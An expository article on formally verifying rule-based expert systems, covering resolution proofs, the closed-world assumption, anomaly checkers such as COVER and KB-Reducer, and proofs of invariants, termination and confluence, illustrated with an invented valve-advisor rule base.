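# Formal proof in rule-based expert systems: what can be proved about written rules and about rules learned from examples

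## Expert systems, deduction and learning from examples

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field by applying if-then rules. Early ones, from the 1960s and 1970s, worked out the structure of chemical compounds and recommended antibiotics. A rule such as "if A and B, then C" is also a formula of logic, so a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) can sometimes prove that a set of rules has some property for every possible input. The value of such a proof depends on its assumptions and on where the rules came from. People write the rules for some expert systems, but for others a program learns the rules from examples, and the value of the proof then also depends on the quality of those examples.

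### The parts of a rule-based system

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in the early 1970s, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984), Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, who helped build it, divide the program into two main parts: a store of medical knowledge, mostly rules, and an inference engine that uses it. Because the two were separate, the team could show its medical experts the consequences of a rule soon after the experts stated it. The separation also lets someone study the rules, up to a point, without studying the rest of the program.

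An expert system's rule base is its set of if-then rules. The inference engine is the program that selects the rules matching the current facts and applies them. Working memory holds those facts. It starts with the description of the case, and the engine adds conclusions as it runs.

A small invented system, the valve advisor, has all of these parts. It advises the operator of a pressurised tank on the basis of three yes/no inputs: high_pressure (the pressure is above its limit), valve_ok (the relief valve works) and sensor_fault (a sensor has failed). Its rule base has three rules:

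- R1: if high_pressure and valve_ok, then open_valve.
- R2: if high_pressure and not valve_ok, then alarm.
- R3: if sensor_fault, then hold.

To hold is to leave the valve as it is. The actions open_valve and hold are therefore incompatible: no operator can do both.

Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, describe exactly how such an engine works, using a simplified version of CLIPS, a rule language. Working memory holds a set W of facts. Each rule has a set P of facts that must be present, a set N of facts that must be absent, a set A of facts to add and a set R of facts to remove. The rule is applicable when every member of P is in W and no member of N is. When it fires, the engine removes R from W and adds A, so the new working memory is (W − R) ∪ A. The engine keeps firing rules until no rule is applicable or a rule halts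 the run. If the valve advisor starts with high_pressure and valve_ok, only R1 is applicable. The engine adds open_valve and stops.

Several rules often apply at once, so the engine needs a policy for choosing among them, called conflict resolution. CLIPS does not fire a rule again until the facts that enabled it have changed, gives precedence to rules that new facts have just enabled, and lets the programmer assign a rule a numeric priority. Rushby and Crow studied a NASA prototype that diagnosed faults in an astronaut's propulsive backpack. Of its 104 rules, 73 only encoded the correct thruster settings.

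None of the valve advisor's rules uses another rule's conclusion. In most rule bases, however, one rule's conclusion can be a condition of another, and an engine can follow such a chain in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the facts. Given A and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", the engine adds B and then C. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether C is true. The engine searches for a rule that concludes C, which requires B, and then for a rule that concludes B, which requires A. It then looks up A or prompts the user for it. MYCIN worked mainly backward and gathered evidence as its reasoning required it.

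### Rules as logical formulas

One can read R1 as an instruction to the engine or as the statement high_pressure ∧ valve_ok → open_valve. The statement is false only when the pressure is high, the valve works and open_valve is false. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe a run of such a system as a sequence of modus ponens steps, each of which infers "B" from "A" and "if A, then B".

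The logical reading leaves some things out. MYCIN gave each fact a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of the evidence, which a plain formula does not include. CLIPS rules can delete facts, so the result of a run may depend on which rule fired first. For that reason, Rushby and Crow deny that such rules are purely statements. The logical reading fits best when the engine only adds conclusions and continues until no more rules match. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) describes the ordinary rule-based system this way, and the valve advisor also works this way.

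Once the rules are written as formulas, the central notion is entailment. A set of statements entails another statement if that statement is true in every situation where all the statements in the set are true. For the valve advisor, a situation assigns true or false to six propositions (three inputs and three actions), so there are 64 situations, few enough to check by hand. With thirty propositions there are more than a billion. Proof methods avoid checking every situation by working on the formulas themselves.

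A proof method is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it can derive everything they entail. Zach (2024), in *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science*, notes that when a method has both properties, provability and logical consequence coincide. Soundness justifies trust in a finished proof. If a complete method has exhausted its possibilities without finding a proof, the premises do not entail the conclusion.

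Many theorem provers use resolution, which Robinson published in 1965 in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle*. Resolution works on clauses, which are lists of propositions and negated propositions joined by "or". The rule "if p, then q" becomes the clause "not p, or q". When one clause contains a proposition and another contains its negation, resolution infers a new clause made of everything else in the two. To prove a statement s, one adds its negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction, which appears as the empty clause. This is valid because the premises entail s exactly when no situation makes them all true and s false.

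Suppose the fact p is given, along with the rules "if p, then q" and "if q, then s". To prove s:

1. p (fact)
2. not p, or q (rule)
3. not q, or s (rule)
4. not s (negation of what is to be proved)
5. not q (from 3 and 4)
6. not p (from 2 and 5)
7. the empty clause (from 1 and 6)

The assumption "not s" leads to a contradiction, so s follows. The proof runs from s back through q to p, the same order as backward chaining. The programming language Prolog answers questions with a restricted form of resolution.

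Robinson proved that a finite set of clauses is contradictory if and only if repeated resolution produces the empty clause. When the clauses contain no variables, as here, the procedure always ends, because resolution introduces no new propositions and only finitely many clauses can be made from the existing ones. But Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide every question of provability in the logic needed for rules with variables, such as "every supplier of a part supplies its subparts", so a search using such rules may never end.

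The same technique can prove facts about a whole rule base. R1 becomes "not high_pressure, or not valve_ok, or open_valve", and R2 becomes "not high_pressure, or valve_ok, or alarm". Resolving the two on valve_ok gives "not high_pressure, or open_valve, or alarm", so whenever the pressure is high, the advice includes opening the valve or sounding the alarm. This single resolution step covers every combination of inputs. Waldinger and Stickel (1992), in *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, use this approach on a larger scale. They encode the rules, the operation of the rule language and facts about the subject as axioms, and give each desired property to a theorem prover as a conjecture.

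### The closed-world assumption

R2 requires that valve_ok be false, but working memory normally lists only what is true, so the engine needs a convention for missing facts. The usual one is the closed-world assumption, which Reiter defined in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). Under this assumption, a basic fact counts as false if it cannot be derived from what the system holds. In Reiter's example, if an airline database has no entry showing that a particular flight connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not, although in ordinary logic this would not follow from the missing entry.

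The convention saves a lot of storage because negative facts far outnumber positive ones. But as Reiter stressed, using it means assuming total knowledge of the domain. He thought this reasonable for most applications, and it surely is for a timetable. It is a stronger assumption for a tank, where valve_ok may be missing because the valve is broken or because the report never arrived. The valve advisor sounds the alarm in either case.

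Closed-world reasoning also affects proofs because a new premise can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens under entailment. For example, adding valve_ok to a working memory that held only high_pressure removes the grounds for the alarm.

The assumption can even produce contradictions. Neither a nor b can be derived from "a or b" alone, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts "a or b". Reiter proved that this cannot happen to a consistent set of clauses that each contain at most one proposition without a negation. R1 and R3 have that form, but R2 contains two propositions without a negation, valve_ok and alarm. If working memory holds only high_pressure, ordinary logic derives neither, and declaring both false contradicts R2. Applying the assumption to the inputs first and deriving the actions afterwards avoids this contradiction. KB-Reducer, a program from AT&T Bell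 Labs that checks rule bases for errors, treats missing inputs as false and then processes the rules level by level, as Preece explains in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*.

### Written rules and learned rules

Here, a deductive system is an expert system whose rules people wrote. For MYCIN, specialists in pharmacology and infectious disease stated what they knew, and programmers turned it into rules, a craft that soon became known as knowledge engineering. An inductive system is one whose rules a program learned from examples. For the valve advisor, each example might record the three inputs on a past occasion and the action an experienced operator took, and the learner would look for rules that reproduce those actions. Inductive logic programming is the branch of machine learning that learns rules in logical form this way. The two names refer only to the origin of the rules, but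 both kinds of system apply their rules by deduction.

Large language models can also be used to produce rules, in a way that does not fit neatly into either category, written by hand or learned from examples. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model answers a series of prompts about a subject, a program translates the answers into Prolog facts and relations, and a human expert checks the result. The resulting Prolog systems ran and answered queries without errors. This is evidence that the programs were well formed, but the expert still has to judge whether their contents are accurate.

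The word "induction" has two largely unrelated meanings. In philosophy, it means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Learning rules from examples is induction of this kind. Such conclusions can be wrong even when every observation is accurate. For example, a relief valve that has opened safely a hundred times may jam the next time.

Mathematical induction, despite its name, is a form of deduction. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for every whole number by showing that it holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for a number n, it also holds for n + 1. Zach points out that soundness proofs rely on it. In resolution, the premises entail themselves, and each new step adds only a clause that the earlier ones entail, so a proof of any length derives only what the premises entail. The same reasoning can show that a condition true when an expert system starts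 remains true however long it runs.

### What "correct" can mean

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, a precise written statement of what it must or must not do, while validation checks whether the system meets the need it was built for. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* expresses the difference as two questions, "Are we building the product right?" for verification and "Are we building the right product?" for validation. *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems* applies the same definitions to expert systems because they are computer programs, and attributes the main difficulty to development methods that do not support such checking. Usage in the field is loose, though. Preece counts verification as one part of validation, and Waldinger and Stickel call their theorem proving validation.

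Rushby and Crow ran into the difference in practice. They had to write their own specification to check the backpack software against, and for the recovery procedure they adopted the strategy already in the code, despite reservations. After a fault on one side, the program always tests the backup mode of both sides, including the failed one, and they believed this exposed the pilot to needless risk. Even a proof that the software followed their specification would not have answered that objection.

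When rules may be learned from examples as well as written, it helps to separate three claims: that the rules fit the examples, that they satisfy a written requirement, and that they are true of the world.

Checking whether rules fit the examples means running them on each recorded case and comparing their answers with the recorded ones. Suppose a log contains forty cases, all at high pressure, and a learner returns the rule "if valve_ok, then open_valve". The rule may match all forty cases but would still open the valve at normal pressure.

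A requirement usually concerns every possible input, so checking it takes a proof or an exhaustive search. The valve advisor satisfies the requirement "never recommend opening the valve unless the pressure is high", because R1 is the only rule that concludes open_valve and R1 has high_pressure as a condition. The rule learned from the forty cases violates this requirement. A rule base with no rules also satisfies it, so meeting the requirement doesn't show that a rule base is useful.

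For R1 to be true of the world, opening the valve must be the right thing to do whenever the pressure is high and the valve works. Here open_valve stands for a fact about the tank rather than a line of advice that the program prints, and reasoning from the text of the rule cannot establish that fact. If the tank contains a poisonous gas, R1 may be wrong no matter how many requirements it meets. R1 may also be right but not fit the log, because someone recorded the wrong action. An inference from examples to the world needs further assumptions about the examples and about which rules could be true, and it often supports only a weaker conclusion, such as the PAC guarantee that a learned rule is "probably approximately correct".

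## Proving that a rule base has no contradictions, gaps or redundant rules

A program can find some faults in a rule base without a specification. Two rules may have incompatible conclusions for the same case, a case may match no rule, or a rule may add nothing to the others. These faults depend on the form of the rules, not their subject, so the same program can check a medical system and one that diagnoses telephone equipment. The program treats the rules as statements and ignores the order in which the inference engine fires them.

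Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, call such faults anomalies and sort them into four types. They define each type in logic, because the builders of earlier checking programs had used words like "redundant" and "conflict" in different senses.

### The four anomalies

The definitions assume that the builders of the system have declared three things: which facts a user may supply, which final conclusions the system may report, and which combinations of facts cannot occur. "Male" together with "pregnant" is the stock example of an impossible combination. A permitted input is a set of facts that a user may supply and that contains no impossible combination. Then:

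- A rule is redundant if, for every permitted input, the system reaches the same final conclusions with the rule as without it.
- A rule base is ambivalent if some permitted input leads to an impossible combination of conclusions.
- A rule base is circular if it contains rules that could fire in an endless loop.
- A rule base is deficient if some permitted input leads to no final conclusion.

A rule is redundant if it duplicates another rule or is a narrower version of one. For example, "if professor and tenured, then faculty" adds nothing to "if professor, then faculty". A rule is also redundant if its conditions can never hold together, or if nothing uses its conclusion, perhaps because someone typed "profesor" for "professor".

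The standard example of circularity is a pair of rules that infer "graduate" from "has a degree" and "has a degree" from "graduate". If the user can never supply one of these facts as an input, at least one of the rules serves no purpose. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal later narrowed the definition to the harmful case, in which a rule that concludes a fact can fire only if that fact is already among the inputs.

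### The valve advisor, case by case

The valve advisor's three inputs give eight possible cases. The only impossible combination is open_valve with hold, so all eight inputs are permitted.

| high_pressure | valve_ok | sensor_fault | Rules that fire | Advice | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | R1, R3 | open_valve, hold | contradiction |
| yes | yes | no | R1 | open_valve | sound |
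| yes | no | yes | R2, R3 | alarm, hold | sound |
| yes | no | no | R2 | alarm | sound |
| no | yes | yes | R3 | hold | sound |
| no | yes | no | none | none | gap |
| no | no | yes | R3 | hold | sound |
| no | no | no | none | none | gap |

"Sound" means only that the system gives some advice and that the advice does not contradict itself. The first case makes the rule base ambivalent, and the two gaps make it deficient. It is not circular, because no rule uses another rule's conclusion. No rule is redundant, because each action comes from only one rule.

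A theorem prover can find the contradiction without listing the cases:

1. not high_pressure, or not valve_ok, or open_valve (R1)
2. not sensor_fault, or hold (R3)
3. not open_valve, or not hold (the two actions are incompatible)
4. not high_pressure, or not valve_ok, or not hold (from 1 and 3)
5. not high_pressure, or not valve_ok, or not sensor_fault (from 2 and 4)

Line 5 means that the rules and the incompatibility can all be true only if the three inputs never occur together. Unless the builders can exclude that case, the rule base is ambivalent. The rules are still consistent with one another, since all of them are true when, for example, every input is false and the system recommends nothing. A prover that tests only for consistency would therefore find no problem, so the check has to test whether the rules stay consistent under every permitted input.

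We have already proved that R1 and R2 cover every case of high pressure. R3 covers every sensor fault, so the gaps are exactly the cases with neither high pressure nor a sensor fault.

### From tables to theorem proving

Checking programs of this kind go back to 1982, when one was described for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised physicians treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe the program in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. It groups the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination, and builds a table for each group showing every combination of the values mentioned in their conditions. The program could do this without patient data and before the inference engine was finished.

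In one of their tables, which is the same size as the valve advisor's, seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan from three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts allowed a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. Among the eight combinations, the checker found one for which two rules gave different doses, one for which two rules gave the same dose, and two that no rule covered. For a gap, it could draft the missing rule's conditions and leave the dose blank for the expert.

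Such a table has m^p rows for p conditions with m possible values each, so it grows quickly as conditions are added. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small only because its rules were divided into many narrow contexts. In Preece and colleagues' own two rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, more than 90 per cent of the rules set the same quantity, so grouping the rules would hardly have made the tables smaller.

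The tables also miss problems that depend on a chain of rules. Given "if p, then q", "if q, then r" and "if p, then r", the third rule is redundant, but comparing rules two at a time does not reveal this. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed that had the same limit. It compared every pair of rules, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n rules, and followed chains only to look for loops.

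Lockheed's next checker, EVA, used a theorem prover. Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues designed it to check systems written in any rule language by first translating them into logic. To test whether a rule is redundant, EVA deletes it, adds its conditions as facts and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. Suppose the rules are "every professor has a doctorate", "everyone with a doctorate is a graduate" and "every professor is a graduate". To test the third rule, EVA deletes it, invents a name that occurs nowhere else, say k, and assumes that k is a professor. The first two rules then prove that k is a graduate. The proof doesn't depend on who k is, so it holds for every professor, and the third rule is redundant. The same test shows that R1 in the valve advisor is not redundant, because the other rules can't prove open_valve from high_pressure and valve_ok.

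To check for ambivalence, EVA takes each combination that the builders have declared impossible and tries to prove all its members together. Whenever the proof needs an input, EVA assumes that the user supplied it. A finished proof therefore lists the inputs that would produce the contradiction. For open_valve and hold, these are high_pressure, valve_ok and sensor_fault.

EVA's developers published only small examples, so it is hard to judge how well the method would have worked on a large rule base. Its check for gaps was also limited, because it looked only for values that appeared in no rule, such as "medium" in a rule base whose rules cover just small and large items.

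### Computing the inputs behind every conclusion

KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed in 1987, works forward from the inputs. For each conclusion it computes a label, which lists the smallest sets of inputs that lead to it. Preece gives an example in which a, b, c and d are inputs:

- if a or b, then p
- if c, then q
- if p and q, then r
- if d and not r, then not p

The first two rules depend only on inputs, so KB-Reducer starts with them. The label of p is "a or b", and the label of q is "c". The third rule needs both p and q, so the program joins their labels with "and" and expands the result to get the label of r, "(a and c) or (b and c)". Any input that contains either pair leads to r, and no other input does.

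Under KB-Reducer's closed-world assumption, "not r" holds when c is missing or when both a and b are missing. If a user supplies a and d but not c, the first rule concludes p and the fourth concludes "not p". These two rules share no conditions, so a checker that compares rules in pairs would probably miss the conflict. KB-Reducer finds it by comparing the labels. It reports a potential contradiction when a set of inputs for one conclusion can be combined with a set for an incompatible conclusion to form a permitted input. In the valve advisor, for example, "high_pressure and valve_ok", which leads to open_valve, can be combined with "sensor_fault", which leads to hold.

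Labels also give a slightly different test of redundancy. In the earlier example, the rules are "if p, then q", "if q, then r" and "if p, then r", and p is the only input. EVA's method finds only the third rule redundant, because the first and third do not entail the second. KB-Reducer reports both the second and the third, because r follows from p by either route in the labels. Either rule can be deleted, since q arises only from p, but deleting both would lose r. The label test therefore follows the definition of redundancy by final conclusions more closely, but someone still has to choose which rule to delete.

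This method can require a great deal of computation. Each input can appear in a label as true, as false or not at all, so n inputs allow up to 3^n sets, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg (1988) accepted in *Knowledge-Base Reduction* that any method guaranteed to find every contradiction and redundancy must be intractable in the worst case. But a rule base reaches that worst case only if its rules distinguish all those combinations, and nobody writes such rules by hand. KB-Reducer checked a rule base of 570 rules in 10 hours of processor time on a workstation of the period and generated 35,000 sets of inputs. Boeing later ran an extended version on seven of its own systems. It found a variety of faults and never met the worst case, though its developers still thought it required a great deal of computation.

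KB-Reducer did not check for gaps, which are the hardest anomaly to check because the program has to consider combinations of inputs that no rule mentions. COVER, which Preece's group built at Concordia University in Montreal, does check for gaps. To limit the search, it combines only inputs that existing rules connect, and it tests small combinations first so that it can skip larger combinations that contain a gap it has already found. For a rule base of 144 rules with 49 inputs of three values each, COVER generated about 11,000 combinations, whereas a complete table would have had 2.4 × 10^23 rows.

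With the first shortcut, COVER may miss a gap that involves two inputs if no rule mentions both. In the valve advisor, no rule mentions both high_pressure and sensor_fault, and both gaps occur exactly where these two inputs are false. COVER would test each input separately but never the two together. When such a search finds no gaps, the result is good evidence that none exist, but not a proof.

### What COVER found in five real systems

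Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five systems: fault diagnosis for NASA's propulsive backpack, advice on choosing adhesive tape at 3M, neurological diagnosis, health-care planning for the UK health service, and fault diagnosis at Bell Canada. Three were in daily use, and the developers of all five considered them finished and adequately tested, but COVER still found errors. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* lists 16 gaps, 5 redundancies and 4 conflicts in the adhesive-tape system, which had 230 rules and other objects. It lists 10 conflicts and 7 redundancies in the Bell Canada system, which had 1,060 objects.

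Some of the errors came from changes to the rules. The health-care planner had a rule that a lucid patient has no problem with mental state. Someone later added the idea of an irrelevant assessment. One new rule made the mental-state assessment irrelevant for lucid patients, and another concluded that an irrelevant category is no problem. Together these rules made the old one redundant, a sign that nobody had fully worked the new idea into the rule base.

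In the same system, two rules applied to homeless patients. One set "going home" to "no", and the other set every home-assessment category to "irrelevant". "Going home" was one of those categories, so the rules gave it two conflicting values. The contradiction is hard to see because the second rule never mentions "going home" by name.

COVER's simplest checks test each rule separately, looking for conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses and declared inputs that no rule mentions. The computation they need grows in proportion to the number of rules. Preece found that these checks detected the highest percentage of faults. The search through whole chains needs more computation, but it never came near its worst case because the chains in all five systems were short. Five systems are too few to generalise from, as Preece and Shinghal point out, but the result suggests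 running the simple checks first. Running them first also helps because one duplicated rule can otherwise produce dozens of reports, one for every chain that passes through it.

Experiments with planted faults give a better idea of what such checkers miss. Preece reviews several in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*. In one, on two systems from the nuclear power industry, groups with a checker found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, in 18 per cent less time. Yet the groups using an enhanced version of COVER still found only 59 per cent of the faults. In another experiment, a simple checker that compared pairs of rules found between 19 and 38 per cent of the planted faults, depending on when in development the experimenters had introduced them. Two methods of testing found between 54 and 92 per cent. That system had only 41 rules and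 was small enough to test exhaustively, which favoured testing.

### Anomalies as symptoms

An anomaly is a sign of a probable error, but the error may not be the one the anomaly suggests. If a rule base contains both "if p and q, then r" and "if p, then r", the first rule is redundant. Someone may have added it needlessly, or the second rule may be missing a condition. In the latter case, deleting the first rule would remove the correct rule and keep the faulty one.

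Many anomalies are not errors. The Bell Canada system contained pairs of rules in which one was a narrower version of the other. Its engine tried rules in the order they appeared, and its developers had put the narrower rule first so that the broader one acted as a fallback. COVER had no information about this ordering, so it reported the pairs. It also reported a missing rule for the case in which a fuse had not blown but the user had replaced it, which would not happen in practice because nobody replaces a sound fuse. Suwa and colleagues had met the same difficulty with ONCOCIN, where rules marked as defaults apply only when the ordinary ones fail, and concluded that an expert must judge each report.

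Preece and Shinghal found that reports of three things were least likely to indicate errors: rules that are narrower versions of others, deliberate loops, and gaps where the right response is to do nothing. The valve advisor's two gaps are probably of the last kind, since there may be nothing to advise when pressure is normal and no sensor is faulty. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* goes further, arguing that completeness checks have little practical use because most of the possible input patterns never occur and experts can only speculate about cases outside their experience. This objection is much weaker for a system with three inputs than for one with fifty, because an engineer can consider every combination of three.

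The contradiction in the valve advisor, by contrast, needs a repair, and there are at least two. When all three inputs are true, adding "and not sensor_fault" to R1 makes the system hold, while adding "and not high_pressure" to R3 makes it open the valve. A checker cannot determine which repair is right, because that depends on whether to trust a pressure reading when a sensor has failed.

For the same reason, a rule base can pass all four checks and still give wrong advice. Suppose an engineer has repaired the valve advisor and filled its gaps, then someone swaps open_valve and hold throughout the rules. The new version advises holding when the pressure is high and the valve works, and opening the valve in cases where the right advice is to hold. It still passes every check that the original passed, because the four definitions use only the pattern of conditions and conclusions and the declared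 combinations. The swap leaves that pattern unchanged, and the two actions are still incompatible.

### Business rules and rules for robots

Commercial software now includes checks of this kind for decision tables, in which each line states a combination of conditions and the resulting decision. Red Hat's software reports conflicts as errors and lists ranges of values that a table does not fully cover. Software AG's warns of a missing rule when a table does not test a probable combination, for example women aged 45 or under. Software AG advises users to add the rule only if the omission was unintended, so a person makes the decision, as with ONCOCIN's checker.

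Researchers have also extended the method to rules that a robot or other system must obey, often called SLEEC rules because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. These rules can refer to times and quantities, which a table of yes/no inputs cannot express. *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects* (Feng, Marsso and Chechik, 2024) translates such rules into logic and uses a program called a solver to look for conflicts, redundant rules and rules that are too restrictive. To test whether a rule is redundant, the solver looks for a situation in which all the other rules hold and that rule fails. If there is none, the rule is redundant.

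When a solver finds a situation, anyone can check it against the rules, but when it reports that none exists, the user has to trust a complicated program that may contain errors. Feng and colleagues therefore extended their solver to write out its reasoning as a proof and provided an algorithm to check it. This algorithm starts from the final contradiction, works backward through the steps it depends on, and discards the rest.

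In one example, robots and people stand along a line, at positions measured from zero. The first rule is that every person must have a robot at the mirror-image position, so a person at 3 needs a robot at −3. The second is that every robot must stand to the right of the rightmost person. If the rightmost person stands at 3, the first rule requires a robot at −3, but the second requires that robot to be to the right of 3, so the rules contradict each other. The same argument excludes every positive position. The proof never uses the fact that nobody stands further right than this person, so the program drops that condition from its explanation of the conflict.

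Feng and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of rules from fields including transport, health and social care. For one conflict, the checking algorithm cut the proof from 1,854 steps to 122. A person can use the shorter proof to trace which parts of the rules produce the conflict and decide which to change.

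## Proving what a rule system does when it runs

Checks for contradictions, gaps and redundant rules treat the rules as statements. They do not show whether the engine ever stops, whether it enters a forbidden state while running, or whether the result depends on which rule fires first. Preece, Grossner and Radhakrishnan, in *Validating dynamic properties of rule-based systems*, call such properties dynamic because they depend on how the system operates at run time, and note that earlier verification work had largely neglected them. Proving a dynamic property requires treating each rule as a program step that adds facts to working memory and deletes others.

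### The recognise-act cycle

Rushby and Crow build up a run from single firings. Write apply(k, W) for the result of firing rule k in working memory W, which is (W − R) ∪ A if the rule removes the facts R and adds the facts A. Write select(W) for the rule that the conflict-resolution policy chooses. The whole run is then a function that calls itself, which Rushby and Crow name RAC, for "recognise-act cycle":

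- If no rule is applicable, or a rule has halted the run, RAC(W) = W.
- Otherwise, RAC(W) = RAC(apply(select(W), W)).

It is difficult to define select exactly because CLIPS's choice depends on which rules have already fired and when each fact arrived. The definition would need the history of the run as well as W, and Rushby and Crow judged that writing it would amount to modelling the core of the CLIPS engine. They left select unspecified instead, and used the name weak verification for proving only what holds under every conflict-resolution policy.

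The valve advisor shows how much can depend on the policy. As first written, it recommends both open_valve and hold when all three inputs are true. Suppose its engineers try to repair this by letting R1 open the valve only when there is no advice to hold:

- R1: if high_pressure and valve_ok are present and open_valve and hold are absent, add open_valve.
- R2: if high_pressure is present and valve_ok and alarm are absent, add alarm.
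- R3: if sensor_fault is present and hold is absent, add hold.

Each rule now requires its own conclusion to be absent, so that it does not fire repeatedly on the same facts. When all three inputs are true, R1 and R3 are both applicable. If R3 fires first, it adds hold, and R1 is no longer applicable, as the engineers intended. If R1 fires first, it adds open_valve, and R3 then adds hold as well, so the repair works only under a policy that fires R3 first.

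The problem disappears if R3 removes open_valve when it adds hold. If R1 fires first, R3 now removes the open_valve that R1 added, and R1 cannot fire again because hold is present. The examples below use this version.

### Invariants and transition properties

An invariant is a condition that is true of the starting state and that every step preserves. To prove that I is an invariant of a rule system, one has to show two things:

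1. I is true of the initial working memory.
2. If I is true of W and rule k is applicable to W, then I is true of apply(k, W).

I is then true of every working memory the system can reach, by mathematical induction on the number of firings. The result holds under any policy because the second obligation covers every applicable rule and does not refer to select.

The valve advisor never has open_valve and hold in working memory together. It starts with inputs only, so this condition is true at first. R1 adds open_valve only when hold is absent, R3 removes open_valve when it adds hold, and R2 affects neither. All three rules preserve the condition, so it stays true in every run.

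Some conditions are true in every run and still fail the second obligation. The valve advisor never recommends open_valve and alarm together, because R1 requires valve_ok and R2 requires its absence. But a working memory that contains high_pressure, valve_ok and alarm satisfies this condition, and firing R1 on it adds open_valve beside alarm. No run reaches that working memory, but the obligation covers every W that satisfies the condition. The proof therefore needs a stronger condition: alarm is present only if valve_ok is absent, and open_valve is present only if valve_ok is present. Every rule preserves this condition, and it implies the original one. Finding such a condition is often the hardest part of the proof.

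A transition property concerns two successive states. To prove a transition property T, one shows that T is true of W and apply(k, W) whenever rule k is applicable to W. For example, the valve advisor never withdraws the advice to hold, because no rule removes hold. Rushby and Crow point out that an invariant combined with a transition property can express some important requirements, including a standard notion of computer security. Weak verification generally cannot establish which answer the program computes, because that may depend on the policy.

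### Termination

A program that runs forever can satisfy every invariant, so termination needs its own proof. The usual method is to find a measure that gets smaller at every step and cannot get smaller indefinitely. The relation "larger than" must be well-founded, meaning it has no infinite descending sequence. Whole numbers from 0 upward have this property, but fractions do not, since 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on descends forever. Rushby and Crow require a proof that W is larger than apply(select(W), W). To prove termination under every policy, one shows that W is larger than the result of applying any applicable rule.

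For a system that only adds facts from a fixed list, the number of missing facts is a suitable measure. It fails for the valve advisor because R3 replaces open_valve with hold, which leaves that number unchanged. Counting hold twice fixes this, so the measure becomes 1 if alarm is missing, plus 1 if open_valve is missing, plus 2 if hold is missing. R1 and R2 each lower it by 1. R3 lowers it by at least 1, because it subtracts 2 for hold and adds at most 1 for open_valve. The measure starts at 4, so no run has more than four firings.

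No general method can find such a measure whenever one exists, and finding one can be hard even for very short programs. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) gives the example of Collatz's function, which starts from a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, stopping when it reaches 1. Whether it always stops was still an open problem in 2025.

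### Confluence

The faulty repair of the valve advisor gave two different results for the same input, which cannot happen in a confluent system. A system is confluent if, whenever two sequences of firings lead from one working memory to two different ones, further firings can bring both to a common working memory. If a confluent system also terminates, the final result is the same whichever applicable rule fires at each point.

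Confluence comes from the study of rewriting systems, in which each rule replaces one expression with another, such as x + 0 with x. Knuth and Bendix's method decides whether a terminating rewriting system is confluent. It examines only pairs of rules whose left-hand sides overlap, because only these can interfere, and checks whether the two results of applying them to the same expression can be reduced to a common expression.

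Rushby and Crow had conjectured in an earlier report that this test could be adapted to rule-based systems. They then refuted their own conjecture with four rules. In each, the engine removes the fact before the arrow and adds the fact after it, and the last rule also requires E to be absent:

- A → B
- A → C
- B → D
- C, not E → D

The only overlap is between the two rules that begin with A. One leads to B and the other to C, and both B and C lead to D, so the system passes the test. But if working memory starts with both A and E, a run through B ends with D and E, while a run through C ends with C and E because E blocks the last rule. The final states differ, so the system is not confluent. The test does not detect this because E appears in neither of the overlapping rules.

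Priorities cause the same problem, because giving one rule priority over another often has the same effect as adding a "not" condition to the other. If we replace the last rule with "C → D" and add "C, E → F" with a higher priority, a run that starts from A and E ends with D and E when it goes through B, but with F alone when it goes through C.

One can still test confluence by trying every starting state. The four rules mention five facts, which allow only 32 working memories. The valve advisor's three inputs have eight combinations, and for each one, the order in which the rules fire does not change the final advice. For larger systems, Rushby and Crow expected such a search to take a lot of computation and be incomplete. They thought a practical test would have to either exclude negative conditions and priorities, which programmers would probably not accept, or analyse the rule base as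 a whole.

### Posing the questions to a theorem prover

Part of Rushby and Crow's model came from Waldinger and Stickel, who worked at the same institute, SRI International, and wanted a theorem prover to discharge such obligations. They call the axioms that encode a rule system its system theory. For the valve advisor, these axioms might include the following:

- Any working memory that contains only permitted inputs is reachable.
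- If W is reachable and rule k is applicable to W, then apply(k, W) is reachable.
- R3 is applicable to W exactly when sensor_fault is in W and hold is not.
- Firing R3 in W produces (W − {open_valve}) ∪ {hold}.

The prover then tries to derive conjectures about the system from these axioms. The termination conjecture is that no infinite sequence of firings exists. An unreachability conjecture could be that no run starting at normal pressure ever produces open_valve. A consistency conjecture could be that no reachable working memory contains incompatible advice.

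Runs can be of any length, so proving conjectures about all reachable states usually requires mathematical induction, which plain resolution does not provide. Waldinger and Stickel built a prover called SNARK that combines resolution with induction. It can also handle rules that delete facts. The axioms describe each deletion explicitly, and because they are statements about working memories, they remain true when the contents of working memory change.

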